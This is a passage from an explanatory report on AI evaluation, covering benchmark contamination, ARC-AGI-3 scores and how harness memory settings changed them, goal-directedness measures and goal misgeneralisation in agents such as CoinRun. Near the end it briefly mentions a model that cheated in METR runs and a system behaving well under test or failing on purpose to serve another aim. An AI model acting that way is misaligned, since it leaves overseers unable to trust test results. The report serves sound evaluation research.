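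### Altered versions of known problems

For *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made templates from 100 problems in GSM8K, a set of school word problems that had been public for three years. Each template produced variants that changed the names and numbers but needed the same reasoning. Models scored lower on the variants, and adding one irrelevant clause cut scores by up to 65%. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) used counterfactual tasks, which keep a familiar procedure but change a rule behind it. GPT-4 was far worse at adding in base 9 than in base 10. Most people would be too, so part of that drop may come from base 9 being harder. New names and numbers leave the difficulty about the same, so the lower scores on the GSM-Symbolic variants are better evidence of poor preparation.

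Those models are several generations old, so we can infer little about current models from their scores. The design also becomes weaker as training data grow, because a model that has practised on thousands of similar problems will pass both the original test and the altered one.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, measured how large this effect can be. Soft contamination is training on what they call semantic duplicates of test problems. A training example is a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test problem, however different the wording. For example, a Python function that flattens nested lists, whatever its variable names and method, is a semantic duplicate of a test problem that asks for such a function.

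Researchers split each benchmark in half, trained the open model Olmo 3 on duplicates of the problems in one half, and tested it on the original problems from both halves. The gains are in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Kind of duplicate | Gain on the duplicated half | Gain on the other half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MuSR, reasoning about short stories | Exact or semantic | about 20 | about 20 |
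| ZebraLogic, logic puzzles | Exact | 11.5 | 6.5 |
| MBPP, simple Python problems | Exact | 17 | 9 |
| MBPP | Semantic | 2 | 7 |

A tester can look for contamination by comparing a model's score on known problems with its score on fresh ones of the same type. After training on exact copies of MBPP problems, this comparison would reveal 8 of the 17 points gained. On MuSR, it would reveal none of the 20. A small drop on altered problems therefore rules out memorised answers, but not heavy practice on that type of problem.

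Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain shallow generalisation if it extends to a benchmark's other problems but not to related benchmarks. Their evidence that the gains don't extend to related benchmarks is weak. For MuSR, the related test was a set of detective stories on which Olmo 3 scored 28%. Guessing gives about 24%, so a modest improvement in reasoning might not have shown up. For ZebraLogic, they used science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles. The evidence that duplicates caused the MuSR gain is stronger, because training on the most similar texts that weren't duplicates barely changed the score.

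### How common is contamination?

Olmo 3's developers publish its training data, so Spiesberger and colleagues could search it. They searched 1% of the general text and all of the later training examples, about 260 gigabytes. They found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. They also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test in one training set, an error that Olmo's developers have since fixed.

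The 76% share of problems with a duplicate is less certain than it looks, because a language model judged each pair. In a check against human labels, this model wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicate pairs. At that rate, if the errors were independent, 100 unrelated pairs would yield at least one false match more than 99% of the time. A second, stronger model rechecked the accepted pairs and must have removed many false matches. The first model also missed some real duplicates.

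Developers' usual filters, most of which search for shared strings of text, would have removed few of these duplicates. The best single filter that Spiesberger and colleagues tried removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates. All the filters combined removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

Even a small amount of contamination may raise test scores. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 training examples in 10,000 are semantic duplicates of test problems. When they mixed artificial duplicates of MuSR problems into training at that rate, three small models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other MuSR problems. They had found no natural duplicates of MuSR in Olmo's data, so the experiment doesn't show whether contamination affected any published MuSR score.

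Faulty tasks can hide the effect of contamination by lowering scores that contamination has raised. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, mentioned earlier, found both problems in that benchmark. When a benchmark has both, its average score can look reasonable because the two errors offset each other.

### Games without instructions

A tester can avoid known problems altogether by inventing a new kind of task. The most developed attempt is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit co-founded by François Chollet. The foundation describes their design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

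Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing changes until the player acts. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The easy first level serves as a tutorial, and later levels combine the mechanics of earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, so a player needs only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry, gravity and other agents with their own aims.

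The designers used program length to check that the games differ. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half the combined length of two separate solutions. This is a practical measure similar to Chollet's generalisation difficulty.

There are 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" ones for testing commercial models, and 55 more for a competition. The private games cover different mechanics and are meant to be out of distribution relative to the public ones. They are also much harder, for both people and models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the official leaderboard, which uses the semi-private set. Because the two sets differ in both mechanics and difficulty, we can't tell whether the score dropped because the private games were less familiar to the model or just because they were harder.

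ARC Prize reports that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it on their first encounter. A typical person may not solve them all.

### How the score works

A player's score depends on how many actions it needs as well as on whether it wins. For a level that people typically complete in $h$ actions and the player completes in $a$, the score is

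$$S=\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap slightly above 100%. The value of $h$ is the median among people who completed the level. An uncompleted level scores zero, and testers stop a model that has used five times the human number. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15.

Because of the squaring, a player that solves every level but needs one and a half times as many actions as the human baseline scores only 44%, while one that matches the baseline on the first three of five levels and then gets stuck scores 40%. The total score therefore barely distinguishes a player that has understood the game from one that hasn't.

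Very low scores are easier to interpret. In March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. With five levels per game, a model would get that score by completing the tutorial level as efficiently as people do in about four of the 55 games and completing no other levels.

| Model | Result published | ARC Prize's harness | Score on semi-private games |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | Standard | 0.50% |
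| GPT-5.6 Sol | by July 2026 | Standard | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Standard | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes that the testing window was too short to run the model at its highest reasoning effort, so its 30% score may understate its ability. The Astra scores come from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, also by ARC Prize.

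These scores should be compared with a human score below 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI has an interest in a low figure, but the average should be well below 100% under this scoring, since many people don't finish and half of those who finish a level need at least the median number of actions. The estimate appears alongside scores for the public games, and people find the private ones harder, so Astra's 62.7% is probably above the average person's score on the same games.

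### One model, two scores

Astra scored 62.7% and 99.9% on the same games, using two harnesses that differ in how much information the model can retain. ARC Prize defines the Standard harness as a minimal interface, identical for every company's models, in which a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features built by the model's developer.

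When OpenAI investigated GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores in July, it found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and short notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction to summarise long histories instead of cutting them. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

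For Astra, ARC Prize tested both harnesses at every level of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With its memory intact, Astra did almost as well without extra reasoning as with it. Under the Standard harness, it did worse with low reasoning effort than with none. This may be because a model without private reasoning reasons in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

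The Provider Adapter result gives a better lower bound on the agent's own maximum. Both columns use the same model and games, so neither harder tasks nor gaps in training can explain the 37-point difference. The agent had been losing memory between moves, which the human players didn't, and this accounted for much of what had looked like an inability to learn new games.

ARC Prize keeps the stricter test because it thinks a generally intelligent system should be able to manage with its own notes, and because a shared interface allows fair comparisons between companies. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports after Astra's launch, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had used different harnesses. Under the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

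Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports a stronger criticism from independent researchers, who warn that Astra's record scores rely on heavy prompt optimisation. ARC Prize's description of the adapter doesn't support this for ARC-AGI-3. The adapter has two settings, which preserve reasoning and summarise long histories, and neither contains hints about the games. OpenAI says it uses the same settings in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex.

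Some other harnesses do contain such help. Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses with three of the public games in mind, then tried them on the rest. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game. On another game, it scored 0% with and without the harness. The harness supplied a strategy that suited some games but was useless in others, so the score partly measured how well its designers had anticipated the test.

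ARC Prize also concludes from the jump to 97.1% that reading the grid isn't what holds models back. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) claims the opposite in its subtitle, that perception rather than planning governs results on ARC-AGI-3. The jump happened in one game, so it can't settle the disagreement. The model could read that grid well enough, but it may not do as well in games with subtler shapes or movements. People see a coloured picture, while a model in these tests reads a text version with 4,096 cells, and the same game can be harder to read in one form than the other.

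### What Astra did in the games

Astra's replays suggest that it worked out the rules rather than finding solutions by chance. It wrote compact notes in an invented shorthand, recording where objects were, which control moved which part, and the planned order of moves. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

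ARC Prize found that the strongest models either fail to understand a game or, once they understand it, play about as efficiently as people do. It had expected that models would still need much more trial and error than people to solve games. The actual pattern makes the benchmark's average resemble an ordinary success rate more than its designers intended.

An agent can be efficient in actions and still be expensive to run. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game, plus $5 for each one they completed.

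### Were the games new to the models?

No model developer has the semi-private games, although testing through a company's servers carries a small risk of a leak. A more serious risk is that a developer trained its model on many similar games. ARC Prize believes something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The public and private puzzles in those benchmarks were alike, and a model could generate new puzzles, potentially millions of them, check its own solutions and train on them.

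ARC Prize's published evidence is a detail from a test of Google's Gemini 3. The prompt contained only grids of numbers and never mentioned the benchmark or its colours. The model's reasoning still labelled 3 as "green" and 6 as "magenta", the colours that the ARC puzzles use. This shows that its training data included information about the format, but not that it was trained on millions of puzzles. The puzzles first appeared in 2019, so the model could have learned the colours from ordinary web text.

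ARC-AGI-3's private games are less vulnerable to this strategy because they were designed to differ from the public ones. But both sets use the same grid and controls and are divided into levels, and developers had about six months between the benchmark's release and Astra's. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports more than a million games played so far. The official leaderboard is meant for systems without special preparation, but outsiders can't verify what went into Astra's training. Astra's 99.9% score is strong evidence that it can learn new games of this kind, but weaker evidence about how it would perform on tasks that look different.

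ARC Prize calls Astra's results meaningful progress towards generalisation but declines to call the model generally intelligent. The games are all deterministic and have a fixed goal, unlike most work.

### Professional and freelance work

Tests based on jobs are more relevant to employers, and they differ mainly in who decides whether the work is good enough. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, uses freelance projects that a person has already completed for pay, so each project is known to be feasible. Human judges compare the agent's result with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. Every model in the ARC-AGI-3 table was released later, so this figure is a baseline rather than a measure of current agents.

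In OpenAI's GDPval, from September 2025, experienced professionals compare a model's work with another professional's without knowing which is which. A model does well if they often prefer its work or call it a tie. The assignments are clearly specified, whereas a freelance project usually also involves many files and more steps, and a mistake in any step can spoil the result.

More recent figures come from the Vals Index, which combines agents' results on finance, coding, legal and tax tasks, weighted by each sector's share of the US economy. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* gives these scores:

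| Model | Vals Index |
| --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 68.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 Max | 58.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 55.0% |

Astra scores far lower on the office tasks than in the games with its memory intact, although its training must have included far more tax forms and contracts than invented puzzles. If unfamiliarity were the main cause of low scores, we would expect the reverse. The comparison is rough, because the two tests measure different things and nobody has published the highest attainable score for the office tasks. Still, it shows that a low score on professional work isn't good evidence that the work is unfamiliar. Long assignments, missing context and strict grading can also lower scores, as they probably did for the coding agents on OpenAI's own research tasks.

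### Wider training or wider generalisation?

People who study these results draw two different conclusions. One is that models still fail on tasks unlike those they have seen. In the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, ARC Prize argued that reasoning models can automate a domain only if they already know a lot about it and training can include an exact check of whether answers are right, and that people don't have these limits. On this view, the low first score on each new benchmark is the accurate measurement, and scores rise later because developers add the missing practice to training.

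The gaps also keep closing, and faster than before. AI systems did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 for about five years. On ARC-AGI-2, the best commercial model in ARC Prize's review of its 2025 competition scored 37.6%, and Claude Opus 5 reached 90.4% in July 2026. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in six months under the same kind of minimal harness. In April, the *ARC-AGI-3* paper still described machines capable of highly efficient adaptation and "paradigm-shifting innovation" as well outside our reach. By September, Astra was learning the benchmark's games with fewer actions than people needed.

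The two conclusions are compatible. A developer could close every gap within months by training on each new kind of task, and the model would still fail on the next kind. It could also happen that practice on enough kinds of task gives a model a general way of learning new ones. The scores on existing benchmarks would rise in both cases, so we need evidence on which the two explanations disagree:

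| Evidence | If only training has widened | If generalisation has widened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First scores on new kinds of task that are equally hard for people | Stay low | Rise from one generation of models to the next |
| Models trained before the kind of task was public | Fail | Often succeed |
| Related tasks that nobody trained for | Improve little | Improve as well |
| Retraining without similar tasks | Scores collapse | Scores fall slightly |

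The first ARC-AGI-3 scores were close to zero at a time when models were already doing well on older benchmarks. This seems to be evidence for wider training, but the harness had also removed the models' memory. ARC Prize or the developers could find out how much this mattered by rerunning the March models with their reasoning preserved. If Claude Opus 4.6 then scored 20%, a good part of the original gap would have had little to do with novelty. A score of 2% would suggest that later models had improved, but it wouldn't show whether the improvement came from training on similar games.

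OpenAI reports anecdotally that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. Because the game is a sequel to a popular one, the training data may already have covered most of the strategy. A fairer test would use a game with no predecessor and have a group of people play it to establish how hard it is.

Testing Astra on related tasks is the easiest of these checks for outsiders to run. If its skill is general, it should also do well on interactive puzzles with a different kind of display and different controls. Tasks with open-ended goals would be an even harder test. If Astra does well only on coloured grids, its 99.9% score reflects the same shallow generalisation that Spiesberger and colleagues described, on a larger scale.

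Retraining the model, as Gangloff and Hůla did with their puzzle solver, would give the clearest answer. Only the developer has the data and money to retrain a model of Astra's size, but outsiders can run the experiment on small open models, such as the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3.

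## Does a lower score mean lost ability or a different aim?

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 games with one harness and 99.9% with another, so the lower score understated what the model could do. A low score can also come from an agent that works well but pursues something other than the goal. The parcel robot's failures at its new site could therefore have three causes, and each needs a different remedy:

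| Cause | Example | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The robot can't do the task | It has never learned to grip tubes | Training |
| It could do the task under better conditions | It can read torn labels, but only if it looks twice | More time, better tools or clearer instructions |
| It competently does something else | It sorts by tape colour, which always matched the right bay at the old site | Training in which tape colour and the right bay don't always match |

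A single misplaced parcel isn't enough to identify the cause. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) recommends looking for stable patterns across similar items instead.

### Estimating an agent's own maximum

The simplest way to estimate an agent's maximum (the best it can do under favourable test conditions) is to try several prompts, tools and time limits and keep the best result. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls an ability latent if prompting or steering (changing a model's internal activity while it runs) can bring it out, and absent if the model would need training to acquire it. The paper counts a model as having an ability only if its average score stays well above a baseline across many questions and prompts, even when the wording changes slightly.

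Keeping only the best result biases the estimate upward. Suppose 20 prompts all have a true success rate of 50%, and we try each on a different set of 50 tasks. The best prompt will typically score about 63% by luck. We therefore need to retest it on new tasks before treating its score as evidence of what the agent can do.

Testers can also supply part of the solution. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which concerns models that handle images as well as text, measures success on a step when the model gets no help with the earlier steps, when it gets their correct results, and when it gets false ones. If the parcel robot places nearly every parcel correctly once someone tells it the address, its problem is reading labels. If false addresses barely change where it puts the parcels, it must be using some other clue.

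### Do models use the abilities they have?

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured models' abilities on small sub-tasks, predicted their scores on tasks that combine them, and compared the predictions with the actual scores. They call the result goal-directedness:

$$GD=\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{J_c-J(\pi_0)}$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the agent's actual score on the combined task, $J(\pi_0)$ is the score from random actions, and $J_c$ is the predicted score for an agent that fully uses its abilities $c$. Goal-directedness is 1 for an agent that fully uses its abilities and 0 for one that acts randomly. Unlike regret, it compares an agent's score with what its own abilities allow, so a weak agent that does its best still gets 1.

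The tests took place in a simulated world with three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 cm high. A model could measure a block any number of times, but each measurement had a random error, typically 10% of the block's height.

| Task | What the model has to do | Sub-tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information gathering | Build the tallest possible tower from two blocks | Estimate a block's height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible | List arrangements, evaluate them, choose one |
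| Plan and execute | Also build the towers, although 20% of actions go wrong at random and 20% of updates contain irrelevant text | The same three, and build a given arrangement |
| Combined | Do all this without knowing the heights | All of the above |

For the first task, a computer took the blocks' true heights and added errors like those the model had made when it only had to estimate a height. It then picked the two blocks with the greatest heights after the errors were added. Their average true height over 10,000 simulated rounds was $J_c$.

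Suppose the blocks are 7, 8 and 10 cm high. The best tower is 18 cm and a random pair averages 16.7 cm. A model that measures a block nine times when measuring is its only task would almost always find the best pair, so $J_c$ is about 18. If it measures each block only once in the full task, it will choose the wrong pair about 18% of the time and average 17.8 cm. Its goal-directedness is then 1.1/1.3, or about 0.85, even though its towers average 99% of the best height.

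Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and most of them didn't fully use their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when it had to estimate heights as part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. The larger tasks' longer text didn't explain the drop. GPT-4o built towers almost perfectly when it only had to build a given arrangement, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to fully using their abilities, and their remaining shortfalls could be due to chance.

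Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" slightly raised its scores on information gathering, and telling it that its answer didn't matter lowered them. Even with encouragement, its scores stayed below the prediction. The models tested are several generations old, so the sizes of their gaps are weak evidence about current models. The researchers also tried reasoning models, but these often invented the environment's replies, which made systematic testing difficult.

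The prediction assumes that a model knows how to combine the sub-tasks. According to the logs, the models nearly always did, although three of the four tasks needed a hint that the first arrangement might not be the best. Even if this assumption holds, $J_c$ is only a lower bound on the agent's maximum, because the sub-task scores also come from one particular set of conditions. Everitt and colleagues tested models without a scaffold, and a good scaffold might have raised the models' scores. Every such estimate is a lower bound, since someone may still find a better scaffold.

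A model can show low goal-directedness because it is pursuing another aim alongside the one in the prompt, not because it lacks effort. Developers train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, and a model that has learned to do this will take fewer measurements.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an agent can keep its skills in a new setting but pursue the wrong goal. They trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels of CoinRun, the platform game described earlier. The agent starts on the left and earns a reward only for reaching a coin, which in training was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided enemies and obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but they generally ignored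 the coin.

This behaviour is hard to see from the success rate alone, which can look like partial success at fetching coins. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on 50,000 test levels, with a somewhat different way of scoring. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A crude program that only runs and jumps to the right got it in 55.50%, because the coin is often on the way. The agent might have gained the extra 3.63 percentage points just by dodging monsters and lava better. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

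The training levels varied in almost every way except the coin's position. The coin was always at the end, so running right earned the same reward as fetching it. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, agents pursued it much more reliably. Thousands of extra levels with the coin at the end would not have had this effect.

### Telling a different aim from incompetence

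In CoinRun, the researchers counted a run as a failure of ability if the agent died or got stuck before reaching either the coin or the end. If it missed the coin but reached the end, they counted the run as goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues a goal that earned rewards in training but doesn't in the new setting.

They also checked which wrong goal the agent had learned by letting it pass through the wall at the end of the level. An agent heading for the wall should stop there, while one just moving right should keep going. The tested agent kept going in all 114 cases.

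For environments small enough to allow the calculation, Langosco and colleagues give a formal test. It compares two explanations of an agent's path $\tau$:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

The first probability is that of the path if the agent is pursuing a goal $R$, averaged over the possible goals. The second is that of the path if the agent is following a fixed rule $d$ without a goal. The weights $\eta$ represent how plausible each goal or rule was beforehand. If the reward is low but the first probability is higher on average than the second, the agent counts as pursuing a different goal.

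On a 20-by-20 grid, paths that led straight to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route. This was an easy test because the researchers generated the paths to match the two kinds of failure. The calculation also soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) add the condition that the agent must also be able to achieve the intended goal in the new setting. They provisionally count a model as able to do a task if it does the task well after being given a better prompt or a small amount of fine-tuning compared with learning the task from scratch. If neither is enough, they attribute the failure to a lack of ability, even if the model competently does something else.

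The CoinRun agents would probably pass. Armstrong and colleagues used an algorithm that compared images from the old and new levels and proposed two possible goals. A person could pick the right goal by choosing between two pictures. After 100,000 more training steps, compared with the original 200 million, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. The algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check this result.

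### Which aim does an agent learn?

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied 108 agents that had learned to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in a maze. Most had trained on one object and then on another. They offered each agent 276 pairs of objects and scored every object so that the difference between two scores predicted how often the agent would choose one over the other. On pairs not used to calculate the scores, the scores predicted the more frequent choice 89.73% of the time. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, even though they had never had to choose between two objects in training. Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second.

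Shape usually influenced these agents more than colour. Langosco and colleagues found the reverse in a similar maze. Their agent had learned to reach a yellow line, and it preferred a yellow gem to a red line 89% of the time. Brown and Young can predict an agent's preferences in their own mazes fairly well from its training history, but the disagreement between the two studies suggests that we can't yet do so for a new kind of agent or environment.

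### Language models with a second aim

Language models can pick up an unintended aim from a prompt alone. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, an early DeepMind model, ten examples of evaluating an expression with two unknowns, such as $j+o-6$, after asking the user for their values. When Gopher then had to evaluate $6+2$, it asked what 6 was before giving the right answer. It could do the sum, but it behaved as if it had to ask at least one question first.

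In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the open model GPT-OSS-20B move through text grids to a goal square. It made more mistakes on larger grids and grids with more walls. Rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping its start and goal, doesn't change the difficulty, and none of these significantly affected the model's performance. Its extra mistakes on larger grids were therefore probably due to difficulty rather than unfamiliar layouts.

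Adding a key to the grid mildly distracted the model. When the model needed the key to open a door, it always succeeded. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs. On grids with two equally short paths, one of which had a key on it, the model picked up the key 67.3% of the time, while an agent that ignored keys would do so about half the time. The researchers suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. The key lowered the model's success rate only slightly, as it reached the goal in 71.4% of these runs, compared with 75.5% without a key.

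Arghal and colleagues also trained a small neural network to decode, from the model's internal activity, what the model represented in each cell of the grid. It identified about 70% of the cells correctly. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded map. They conclude that a substantial share of the failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

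Some of that agreement would arise by chance. In mazes, where only one of the four moves is right, the decoded map accounted for 37.4% of the wrong moves, while a random map would account for roughly 25%. Across all moves, the real grid matched the model's behaviour better than the decoded map did. Altering the internal activity at a single layer didn't change the model's moves, so the researchers haven't shown that the model uses the decoded map.

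### Measuring tendencies as well as abilities

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* proposes measuring a model's propensities, or systematic tendencies, alongside its abilities. More ability never makes success less likely, but a tendency can be too strong or too weak. Suppose a model has to choose between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value, $15, but a very cautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one goes for the $500. The proposal therefore gives each question a band of suitable tendencies, from $b_l$ to $b_u$:

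$$P(\text{success})=A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta-b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u-\theta)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the strength of the model's tendency, $a$ sets how sharply success falls at the edges of the band, and $A$ scales the curve so that it peaks at 1 in the middle. If the band has no upper limit, the formula reduces to the standard item response theory formula for ability.

The researchers measured four tendencies: risk aversion, extraversion, a preference for red over blue, and willingness to answer without knowing the answer. Models from the same family could differ widely. With no instruction on how cautious to be, Llama 3.2 scored −2.79 for risk aversion (extremely risk-seeking) and Llama 3.3 scored 0.78 (slightly cautious).

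To test whether tendencies help predict success, the researchers took a predictor that used only the abilities each question requires and added ratings of the tendencies the question calls for. On six existing benchmarks, the ratings raised the average AUC by only 0.019 when the benchmark was left out of the predictor's training, which is where prediction is hardest. Prediction improved for 10 of 12 models. When the benchmark was included in training, the gain was 0.0015 and not statistically significant. The researchers expect tendencies to matter more for agents that work on long tasks, but they haven't tested this.

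### Why a lost aim can do more harm

Shah and colleagues compared the two kinds of failure in one agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing useful. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed the partner skilfully and lost points throughout, although it could observe the losses. Its skill at following made it score lower than an agent that did nothing or moved at random, which would usually have scored 0 or 1.

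Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent without the skill it needs can only cause accidents, whereas a skilled agent with the wrong goal can use its skill to cause arbitrarily bad outcomes. Accidents can be very serious, as with a self-driving car that can't see in fog, and a wrong goal can be harmless, as with a game-playing agent that runs past a coin. But greater skill tends to prevent accidents, while it makes an agent with a harmful aim more effective.

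A wrong aim can also be harder to notice than lost ability. If the parcel robot jams, the line stops and someone comes to look, but if it sorts medicines by tape colour, it keeps working at full speed and sends some to the wrong place until a customer complains. Faster motors or a better gripper would increase the number of misdirected parcels.

### Can we separate aim from ability by watching?

One objection is that the same behaviour fits many combinations of aims and beliefs. A robot that takes a parcel to bay 3 may be aiming for bay 3, or for the correct bay after misreading the label. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a related problem, goal-environment ambiguity, in which two goals can produce identical behaviour throughout training but different behaviour elsewhere. METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol reflect a similar ambiguity about the runs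 in which the model cheated.

The problem is worse if an agent's behaviour depends on whether it is being tested. Arghal and colleagues note that a system with a different aim could behave well during a test, or deliberately fail it, if that served its aim. A deliberate failure would look like a lack of ability, but better tools wouldn't raise the score.

Testers can often separate the explanations by changing the situation. If the robot takes a parcel to bay 3 even when a clear label says bay 5, misreading is unlikely. Letting the CoinRun agent pass through the wall was the same kind of test. In principle, such experiments can identify an agent's goal if the agent always acts optimally, sees everything and generalises perfectly, and the tester can build any environment. Arghal and colleagues doubt that language models meet these conditions. In practice, testers can only separate explanations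 that someone has thought of.

An agent's internal activity provides evidence about its beliefs that its behaviour alone can't, but the experiment with GPT-OSS-20B shows that this evidence is still uncertain.

Another reply is that we may not need to know what an agent wants. Shah and colleagues define an agent's goal by the task its behaviour accomplishes, whether or not the agent represents that goal internally or wants to pursue it. The manager only needs to know that the robot follows the tape when the tape and the label disagree, and that a little retraining corrects this. She then knows what to expect with similar parcels, but not what the robot will do at a third site, where the tape might match some other feature that nobody has tested.
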